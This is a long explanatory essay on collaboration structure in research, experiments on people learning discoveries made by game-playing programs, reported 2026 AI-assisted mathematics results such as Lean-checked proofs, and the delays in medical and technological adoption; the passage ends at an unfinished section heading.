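Even if contact took no time or effort, too much of it could leave everyone working on the same idea. David Lazer and Allan Friedman showed how with a simulation in their 2007 paper, *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*. Each simulated person has a solution to a complex problem and looks at the solutions of the people they are connected to. If one of those is better, they copy it. Otherwise, they try a small change to their own and keep it if it helps.

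When everyone is connected to everyone else, a good early solution spreads at once and the average quality jumps. But soon everyone has the same solution, and if no small change improves it, progress stops. When each person sees only a few neighbours, good solutions spread slowly, so people explore different approaches for longer and eventually find better ones. On simple problems, where small improvements always lead to the best solution, fast sharing doesn't have this drawback.

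The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar trade-off in a model of scientists sharing evidence: less connected communities settled on the better method more often but took longer. The scientists choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that is, unknown to them, slightly better. Each tests whichever method looks better and shares the results. If early tests of the new method happen to go badly and everyone hears about them, they may all drop it and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a less connected community, some scientists never hear about these results and keep testing the new method.

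*Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested the effect of contact in an experiment. 144 students in groups of six combined ingredients to cure an imaginary virus, and the best cures depended on two separate intermediate discoveries (Pacific Standard, *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*). In some groups, members could see everyone's solutions, while in others they could see only some members' solutions. None of the fully connected groups found the most complex cures, while the partially connected groups had a 58% success rate (ASU News, *The pitfalls of knowing more*, 2016). The partially connected groups kept a wider variety of solutions, which they could later combine.

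The task favoured separation because it required two lines of work, but complete isolation would not have helped, since somebody had to combine the two discoveries. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) later found, in a model, that an intermediate degree of separation worked best.

Other results favour more contact. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best spot on a hidden landscape, a problem meant to suit poorly connected groups. The well-connected groups did better (*Collaborative Learning in Networks*, 2012). Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor re-examined Zollman's model and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, for example when there are few scientists, small experiments and little difference between the methods (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really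 More?*, 2017). Scientists also became less productive when the First World War cut them off from foreign research. Most fields would therefore probably gain more from better contact than from less, except when a hard problem needs several rival approaches.

### AI as a collaborator

An AI system that knows many specialities could lighten the burden of knowledge. Hoff and Mazor might have asked it how to build their chip. There are signs that AI can replace some collaborators. Hao and colleagues found that papers whose authors used AI had fewer junior scientists. In a 2025 experiment, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble real product-development problems. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. AI also led technical and commercial staff to propose more similar mixes of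 ideas, as if each had consulted a colleague from the other side. But the experiment was a one-day workshop, and a research project may depend on knowledge that no AI system has.

The time saved on coordination would be modest. In the earlier example, suppose AI lets teams of five do what teams of twenty did. Twenty people could then form four teams with 760 hours a week for research between them, instead of 610, which is only 25% more. The much larger gain is that they could run four projects at once instead of one, bringing total output to as much as five times its old level. But if each project still takes the same number of steps in the same order, a single project would go at most 25% faster.

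If most scientists consult the same few AI systems, they may get the same advice. Laboratories that never communicate could then all abandon the same promising method, much like Zollman's fully connected scientists. Research that uses AI already covers a slightly narrower range of topics than other research, though shared advice may not be the reason.

AI also makes it easier to keep approaches separate. A scientist who spends years on an unpopular method risks their career, but a laboratory can assign some AI agents to that method and withhold the others' results from them. James Evans, one of the researchers behind the 2017 study of team size, recommends a similar separation for human scientists. In the UChicago News article *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, he says funders should back many small and largely disconnected efforts, as venture capitalists do.

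The best amount of sharing depends on how reliably a field can test ideas. In mathematics, a proof checker settles whether a proof is valid, so agents can share finished proofs without the risk in Zollman's model that bad luck discredits a correct result. But they could still all pursue the same unproductive strategy. In medicine, a small trial of a good drug can easily fail by chance, so there is more reason to let some teams continue independently.

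## Can people learn what a machine has discovered?

Sharing a machine's discovery helps only if people can learn it. Board games are a good place to measure this because programs have outplayed people for years and the players' moves are on record. Researchers have looked most closely at Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, partly with moves that broke long-standing rules of good play.

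### Seventy years of professional Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. For every position they asked KataGo, another superhuman program, what it would have played. They then scored the player's move by how much worse it was:

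decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the player's move scores 97. The average quality of players' moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17.

To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence no earlier game contained. That move should come later as the records grow, and for decades it did. After AlphaGo, players began making it earlier in the game. The quality of these novel moves also improved by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for other moves. Novel moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves before AlphaGo, and the gap shrank to about 0.1 points afterwards.

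Players could have achieved some of this by memorising what the programs played, so Shin and colleagues tested that explanation. About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players responded better immediately after an opponent departed from the program's preferred moves, too. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory so that copied sequences would no longer count as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

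Memorised openings therefore can't explain all of the improvement, but the tests don't show how much they explain. A player can memorise a pattern for one corner and use it on an otherwise unfamiliar board. A move that KataGo rejects may also be one the player memorised from another program.

### Seeing the program's reasoning

For about a year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, professionals could see its moves but had to guess the reasons for them. In April 2017, Baker and Fan wrote in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that players of all levels were testing new moves. But Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, found that this did little to improve the quality of play at first. They compared 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020 with a program's best moves, and the gap barely narrowed in those first 18 months or so after AlphaGo's victory.

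The gap between human and machine play in Go narrowed markedly after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero came out. Leela Zero displays the moves it has analysed, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation of the game. The improvement was mostly in each player's first 50 moves. From move 51 to move 140, players did no better than before AlphaGo.

South Korea's military service provides a useful comparison because it cut some players off from the programs for 18 to 24 months. Players with access improved once they could see the programs' reasoning, while those without it did not. Professionals were therefore probably not just improving with time, though conscripts may also have practised less in general. A harder problem, as the essayist Karlsson points out, is that Leela Zero also let professionals play against a superhuman program and use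 it to analyse any position, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing the reasoning from the effect of that practice.

Players needed much less help with a discovery that fits into a single move. In January 2017 AlphaGo played 60 games online under a pseudonym. It often placed a stone near the corner, at the "3-3 point", much earlier in the game than people thought wise. In May Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, did the same on the seventh move of a game against AlphaGo, according to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017). Copying the move took a few months at most, but a player also has to know when to use it and how to follow it up.

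Professional Go players have apparently learned to enter complicated positions without learning to play them as well as a machine. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depended on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level, close to that of games played by Go programs. But it had begun rising after 2008, years before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo can't be the only cause. People still make more mistakes as the fights accumulate, while the programs in the comparison seem to keep their error rates low.

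### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players mostly had to work out for themselves what the programs had learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero and teach it to people. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

Inside AlphaZero, each chess position becomes a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and searched for the simplest direction that fitted a particular kind of plan:

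minimise ‖*v*‖₁, subject to constraints taken from AlphaZero's play

Here *v* is the direction, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Keeping this sum small forces most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The team kept a concept only if another program could learn it from examples and it contained information missing from human games. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each concept, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

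Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's answers, along with the continuations it had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
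|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one of the practice puzzles, one grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back. That pawn move weakened the defence of the opponent's king, which later allowed AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, but later solved two of four new ones.

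This is encouraging but weak evidence. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The scores could also understate what the players learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. On a concept that involved gaining space instead of winning back material, one player solved an early puzzle but missed a later one.

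Schut and colleagues suspect that human rules of thumb make AlphaZero's ideas harder to learn. Chess players learn to bring the king to safety early and to value material highly, whereas AlphaZero drops either principle when another move is better. The participants were among the best players in the world, so less expert players might need many more examples.

### A better solution that disappeared

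A discovery also has to pass from the first people who learn it to others. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, tested this with 177 people and a puzzle. Players have 15 seconds to choose eight moves around a small network, and each move wins or loses points. People tend to avoid any path that starts with a large loss, even when it leads to larger gains.

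The researchers arranged players in chains of eight. Each person saw the previous player's moves and score, then tried the same network. In half of the chains, an algorithm took the second position. It performed about as well as a person overall, but it accepted large early losses. If its own solution scored lower than the previous player's, it gave the next player that player's solution instead. The researchers built 800 pairs of chains, half of them on networks where avoiding losses was a mistake.

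On those networks, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than otherwise expected, eight times the usual gain from one person to the next. The second person after the algorithm scored about 13 points more, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Everyone later in the chain gained nothing, although the researchers had predicted a lasting benefit.

The players did not know which solutions came from the algorithm, so distrust of machines can't explain the loss. When two solutions had the same score, players copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's than from a person's. They also tended to avoid human solutions that contained large losses. Each player saw only one example on each network and never played that network again, so they had little chance to learn why an early loss was worthwhile.

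### A discovery that survived

Three years later, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) gave people better conditions for learning. The researchers recruited 1,155 people for a similar game with ten moves. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 points reached a part of the network where every move earned 400, for a maximum of 2,650. A machine could find this strategy after about five minutes of training.

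The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were machines. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves on four networks, repeated them, tried each network themselves and compared the results. Every network was new to them, so memorising a route would not help.

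Among the 600 people in the populations without machines, only one found the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations with machines, people learned it at first, and in nine it survived to the last generation. Many understood what they were doing. After watching a demonstrator, 40% of the learners in the populations with machines described the strategy in writing, compared with 2% in those without them.

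"Survived" means that the best player in the last generation averaged more than 2,000 points, which is a fairly low bar. The advantage over the human-only populations fell from about 405 points per game in the first generation of learners to 229 in the fourth, partly because one human-only population had by then found the strategy on its own.

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to change what people do in the long run. People must be unlikely to find it themselves, they must be able to learn it and pass it on, and its advantage must be easy to see. In the researchers' simulations, machine discoveries persisted when each learner copied the best performer, but almost never when learners copied someone at random.

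A discovery is also more likely to survive in a larger group. In the last pilot before the main experiment, 9 of 20 people who saw the strategy could imitate it without error. If each person in a chain has that 45% chance of learning it, the strategy has only a 4% chance of surviving four steps. If just one person in a generation of eight knows it, each learner in the next generation has a five-in-eight chance of seeing that person among the five candidates. If everyone who sees the expert chooses them and has the same 45% chance of learning, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the eight learners picks up the strategy. Six of the 15 real populations still lost it, perhaps because people demonstrated it less clearly than the algorithm did in the pilot.

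The pilots also show how easily the experiment could have failed. In the first version, people could not repeat the strategy even after seeing it. In the second, only 4 of 10 could reproduce it after the researchers showed it to them in writing. People also struggled when they had to take an exact number of large losses. When the researchers made the game easier, most people learned the strategy, but some found it without help. The final rule was to take a loss whenever one was offered. The experiment shows that people can preserve a machine's discovery, but the researchers chose one that was hard to find and easy to learn, so it doesn't show how many real discoveries are like that.

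### From games to science

People find a machine's discovery easiest to learn when they can state it briefly, see that it works better and fit it into what they already do. The fit matters less if they can practise. In both of Brinkmann's experiments, the machine's solution went against people's dislike of losses, but it lasted only in the second, where learners could choose whom to copy and tried the strategy repeatedly with feedback. Go players improved most after they could practise with a program that evaluated every move.

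Scientists rarely get feedback like that. A Go player learns the result of a game the same day, and a program can rate any alternative move in seconds. A biologist who follows a machine's suggestion about the cause of a disease may wait years for an answer, and a good idea can fail because of a badly run experiment. Schut and colleagues note that the truth is much easier to check in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine. Mathematics comes closest to Go, but a proof checker only confirms that an AI-written proof is valid. It doesn't rate the ideas in the proof or show which will help with the next problem.

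The players in these studies also did not need a long apprenticeship in an unfamiliar method, unlike the physicists who learned Feynman diagrams. The professionals had spent years mastering their games before they learned anything from the programs, and the volunteers needed only minutes to learn theirs.

Most of the programs in these studies, however, could not explain themselves in words. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that superhuman models can now justify their moves in English, and suggests that this could speed up human learning. It probably will, but an explanation may not be enough, since most people in the pilot failed despite written instructions. A scientist may also need exercises, quick feedback and a simpler version of the idea. An AI tutor could supply all three in mathematics or programming, but in a laboratory science the feedback would still have to wait for the experiment.

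## Mathematics in 2026: results arriving faster than understanding

Mathematics is the clearest test so far of how fast a science can advance when machines make many of the discoveries. Mathematicians have no experiments to wait for, and during 2026 computers became able to check even enormous proofs within days. Most of the remaining delay comes from people, who want to understand a result before they use or teach it.

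### Checking by computer

Checking a major proof used to take years. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, but a reviewer found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to repair, according to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*. Referees spent years on Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and still could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express. Hales turned to computer checking, but translating the proof into code took about 20 work-years.

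AI has made that translation much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had put a known proof of Fermat's last theorem into Lean in 11 days. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step against the rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

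A result that passes such a check is a verified finding, meaning that the field has confirmed it by accepted methods. It becomes an understood finding when mathematicians can also explain, defend and contest it. In 2026, mathematicians understood some findings almost as soon as they were verified, but they have yet to understand others.

### A disproof that mathematicians soon simplified

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements that do much better. They have at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

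The same month, nine mathematicians published a shorter and somewhat more general proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They explain that Erdős's grid corresponds to a simple number system, the numbers *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole, while the model used a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. These systems contain so many numbers of length exactly 1 that shifting points by them creates far more unit distances than the grid has. Mathematicians had already used most of the proof's ingredients on other problems.

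The model's argument relied on many prime numbers that factor in a special way in these systems. After reading it, Will Sawin saw that a single prime was enough. In the simplified proof, δ is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Others began improving the result almost at once. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a public discussion of how large δ could be, which opened the day after OpenAI's announcement.

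*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a second AI system later reached the main structure of the proof without internet access. The second system's developers already knew that the conjecture was false, but the result suggests that the first discovery was not a fluke.

### Two experts and a faster algorithm

Computer scientists absorbed another result even more thoroughly. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps. Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* points in a network takes about *n*³. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and researchers came to assume that both were the best possible.

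An internal Anthropic model disproved both assumptions in one session, without human input, while working on a question about cryptography. Anthropic shared the algorithm with two specialists in September, and on 5 October they published a full account, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026). The exponents fall to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The algorithm has no practical value yet, because even with a billion numbers the lower 3SUM exponent alone saves less than 2% of the steps, and the method has huge overheads. The result matters because it removes a barrier many people thought was permanent.

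The new algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer are needed. Standard fast methods split the job into a tree of smaller multiplications and carry out all of them. This one follows only the branches that lead to a needed entry, and the hard part is proving that those branches are few enough.

In less than five weeks, Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the presentation and replaced one part of the argument with known methods. They also developed a version that disproves three further conjectures in some cases. They left out slightly better exponents because the algorithms that achieve them were much more complicated. After they finished, an Anthropic model checked the main results in Lean.

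They had several advantages that few people studying an AI result will have. Both had worked on these problems for years and had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success. The algorithm built on work from the early 1980s that they knew well. Claude helped them with the writing and with checking details, and Anthropic offered to pay them.

Researchers in their field were also ready to use the result. They had spent decades finding ways to turn one problem into another, mostly to show that if 3SUM was hard, other problems were too. Many of these conversions also work as algorithms, so the result immediately gave faster methods for dozens of problems.

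Fast matrix multiplication is a similar case. In October, OpenAI published a method that lowered the exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25, and outside researchers had re-proved the result by late November, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

### Proofs that few people can read

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had a very different reception. The company's AI agents found it in 88 hours, at a cost NPR estimates at $6 million to $10 million. OpenAI published Lean code with the paper, so mathematicians soon accepted the result, though they were learning little from it. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or explain how the ideas fit together.

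The Lean code may not help readers much either. According to The Indian Express, a preprint found that the formal proof did not follow the paper's argument. The theorem is still proved, but if the preprint is right, a reader stuck on a step in the paper can't simply look it up in the code.

Bad writing was a problem elsewhere too. In August Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a nearly 100-page paper, written with Claude, that settled a well-known question about the six-dimensional sphere. Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling it "so poorly written". Part of the delay in understanding therefore comes from poor writing rather than the depth of the ideas, and better writing could remove it.

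In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. They had been working on the problem before OpenAI's announcement, so their success is not good evidence that anyone learned from OpenAI's proof.

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October, in 372 groups of related results, were hard to deal with because there were so many. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them because one contained a sign error and the other two used its faulty construction. This shows how an error can spread when AI builds on its own unchecked results. By mid-October, 300 of the remaining 719 main results, or 42%, had Lean proofs. For the rest, people still had to check the argument themselves or get a machine to formalise it.

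Mathematicians, by contrast, can build on records in the degree–diameter problem with almost no need to absorb them first. A computer can confirm that a network satisfies the rules, and the search for a larger one can start from it immediately, even if nobody knows why that network is good. By 7 October, new records had replaced old ones in 80 of the table's 126 cases, according to DeBardeleben.

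### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude began serious work on the Riemann hypothesis on 6 October and had proved a generalised version by 16 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read.

The next day, the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified both the proof and the statement, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One independent checker checked the proof in about three minutes and another in 28. Reviewers also confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, so the program had not proved an easier statement by mistake.

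A rival proof shows how much Lean can speed up checking. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced a 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for 12 years without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, but they were still working through it. Checking it was taking far longer than checking Alpöge's Lean proof, even though nobody could read the Lean proof. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* notes that without a Lean version it was too early to say whether Masullo's draft was correct.

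Alpöge admits that he is not an expert in the parts of the claimed proof that Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo began writing a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. He posted 164 pages on 21 November and expanded them to 265 the next day. The guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one central inequality, but it does not prove the inequality. He explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that the guide reduces the inequality to 13 further statements and fully proves none of them. These gaps are only in the human account, since the Lean code proves the theorem completely.

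On 29 November the AI company Axiom Math extended the proof's method to a broader family of functions, in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026). Its abstract describes the core of the method in one sentence. The proof estimates one quantity from above and from below, the largest terms agree, and what remains is an estimate for a sum over prime numbers. So a person or an AI system had extracted the main idea within nine days. But the paper lists the company as its only author, so it is weak evidence that people understood the method well enough to use it themselves.

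### Can AI do the simplifying too?

Some mathematicians expect the difficulty to be temporary because AI can also simplify what it finds. Alpöge predicted on releasing the Riemann proof that it would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of about 300,000 lines designed to be more readable and a compact one of about 76,000. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version the next day.

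An AI system can safely delete or rearrange steps in a Lean proof, because the checker will reject any change that breaks the proof.

The roughly 230-fold drop from 17 million lines to 76,000 exaggerates how much clearer the proof became. Alpöge acknowledged that the original contained a lot of unnecessary code. The number of lines also depends on the system that writes them. According to *Beyond the Library* (2026), one AI system formalised the unit distance disproof in 14,831 lines and another used about 33,000, although both assumed the same two earlier theorems.

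A short proof can also be hard to follow. A reader needs to know which step contains the new idea and why anyone would try it, and Lean cannot score how well a proof explains either. The best explanations so far have come from people working with AI. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, for example, used Claude throughout but decided themselves what to leave out.

An Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when certain equations can be reversed. In July, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, discussed the counterexample at length with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to work out where it might have come from. He concluded that the Anthropic model was very unlikely to have found it by brute force. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, argues that someone like Tao will always have to connect AI's discoveries to human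 knowledge.

In 2026, AI shortened the work of explaining a proof, but in these cases an expert still had to judge the explanation. That may not always be necessary. AI's explanations have improved quickly, and a model that can find the right simplification for an expert may soon be able to do it for a student.

### Two objections from leading mathematicians

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. One of them, James Maynard, told NPR that the aim had been to understand the problem, not just answer it. He also thought the episode could have shown how well people and AI can work together, but had turned into a messy fight.

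Tao, another Fields medallist, said in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October that blindly optimising for solved problems was now "actively harmful" to the long-term health of mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers without being their destination. Mathematicians often learn more from failed attempts and partial progress than from the solution, so a machine that goes straight to the answer may prevent them from developing other ideas along the way.

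The 3SUM result offers some support for this. If a machine had solved the problem 30 years ago, computer scientists would have had less reason to work out how it related to so many others, and those connections made the solution so useful. But the solution has also led to new questions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list many, including whether a faster method exists for finding three points on a line. Nobody can yet tell whether mathematics will lose more by missing useful connections than it gains from new questions.

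A more immediate risk is that young researchers will leave their subjects. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt. If they did leave, as mathematicians once left foliations because of Thurston, fewer people would be there to take in the next results.

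### What the dates show about delay and capacity

| Result and date of release | Finding it | Checking it | Absorbing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, 20 May | One run of unknown length | By nine mathematicians, within the month | Simplified within the month |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 September | 88 hours | Lean code came with the paper | Very little learned after two weeks |
| 3SUM and shortest paths, 5 October | One session | By two experts in under five weeks, then in Lean | Simplified and extended before release |
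| 722 manuscripts, 6 October | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, on average | 42% in Lean by mid-October | Too early to measure |
| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | About six weeks | One day in Lean | Human account unfinished, method extended after nine days |

The Navier–Stokes proof took 3.7 days to discover, and mathematicians had spent 14 days trying to absorb it when they reported learning so little. If the next step had to wait until people understood the proof, even instant discovery would make discovery and absorption together at most 1.26 times faster. The true figure would be lower, because two weeks was not enough to understand the proof.

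Research moves much faster when the next step does not have to wait. Only 54 days passed between the start of serious work on the Riemann hypothesis and Axiom Math's extension, a period that covers two successive results, one of them among the most famous in mathematics. Machine checking made this possible because Axiom Math did not need to wait for experts to agree that the first proof was correct.

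Capacity is harder to estimate, but the 3SUM case gives a rough guide. If two experts spent five full weeks on each of OpenAI's 372 groups of results, the work would take about 80 working years. American departments that grant doctorates had about 6,000 mathematicians in the early 1990s, so a group of that size could handle one such release in little more than 1% of its working year. A release like that every month would take about a sixth of the group's time. Minor results would probably take less time to check, but the estimate also treats mathematicians as interchangeable. Only a handful may know enough about any one problem, and they could be overwhelmed long before the profession as a whole.

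This evidence covers only about six months, from late May to early December, and the Riemann proof is only two weeks old. It also comes mostly from famous problems, which attract experts as soon as anyone solves them. The two cases that people absorbed fastest relied largely on ideas that specialists already knew. A typical manuscript among the 722 has no experts waiting to read it, so a careful reading may come much later, if at all.

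## How long accepted results take to reach practice

Mathematicians can use a proof as soon as a computer has checked it. A medical discovery helps patients only after years of trials, and many doctors then take years more to change their practice. Only weak evidence supports the common estimate that the whole process takes 17 years.

### Where the 17 years come from

*Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000) combined estimates from several studies, each covering a separate stage. For the last stage, Balas and Boren took nine procedures, including flu vaccination and mammography, and divided each one's current rate of use by the number of years since a landmark trial. Use had grown by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, so a new procedure would need 15.6 years to reach half of the patients who should get it. About six of those years pass before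 the evidence appears in reviews and textbooks. Earlier steps, such as getting the original study published, bring the total to about 17 years.

The total depends heavily on setting the target at half of patients. By the same method, reaching 30% of patients would take about 11 years in all, and reaching 80% about 26. The calculation assumes that nobody used the procedure before the trial and that use then grows by the same amount each year. The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) repeated the estimate as "about 15 to 20 years", without these qualifications.

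Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that few were comparable. Some measured from ethics approval, others from a patent or a first publication. Most measured to a later publication, a guideline or a product launch, and only Balas and Boren measured the delay until a result was put into use. Two other studies also reported 17 years, but one traced citations between papers on the care of newborns, and the other gave 17 years as the longest time from discovering a drug to selling it. Morris and colleagues suspect that estimates cluster around 17 years partly because older records are hard to find. They also note that one stage in Balas and Boren's sum could take from 6 to 13 years, and that allowing for this raises the total to 23 years.

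Some of this delay is waste, but some is useful caution. Experts took up to 13 years to recommend clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks after trials had shown that the drugs worked. Doctors should have been more cautious with lidocaine, which they gave to heart-attack patients for 25 years with no evidence that it helped.

### Counting from the first discovery

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) measured from a much earlier point, the first publication or patent describing a treatment. They looked at treatments that had been declared effective in studies with more than 1,000 citations. The median time from a treatment's first description to the first of these highly cited studies was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years (quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*).

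The median lag was 17 years for treatments whose benefits held up, and 44 years for those that later studies contradicted or found less effective. Many treatments in the second group were old substances, such as vitamin E, for which researchers claimed large new benefits in the 1990s. Their long lags are therefore weak evidence of how slowly medicine takes up good ideas.

Working backwards from famous treatments also leaves out the discoveries that never led to a treatment. Of 101 very promising findings that leading basic science journals published between 1979 and 1983, only five had led to a licensed treatment by 2003, and doctors used only one of those widely. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* found that human testing came about eight times faster when an author worked in industry. Companies may speed up testing, but they may also choose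 the findings closest to being useful.

*Timelines of translational science* measures from an even earlier point, the start of research on the science behind a drug. The median time from that point to the first approved drug was 36 years, 29 of them before the first clinical trial. If AI made the first 29 years instant and the remaining stages still took eight years, the delay formula would give a speed-up factor of about 4.6. That is an upper limit, because much of the early work also consisted of experiments.

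### New technologies across countries

Technologies outside medicine have often spread slowly too, though newer ones spread faster. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. They inferred when each country adopted a technology from how its use grew over time, since growth is fastest just after adoption. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, but the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later the technology was invented. The method is rough, and they discarded about a third of their estimates, mostly because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

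*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
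| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Part of this acceleration comes from the choice of technologies. A 2009 invention cannot have a 40-year lag in data that end in 2023, so the data omit any recent technology that will take decades to spread. 4G also built on phone networks that countries already had. Still, the difference between the telephone and the internet is too large to dismiss, and the acceleration began long before computers.

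A technology can arrive after a short lag and still not be used much. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

### What takes the time in drug development

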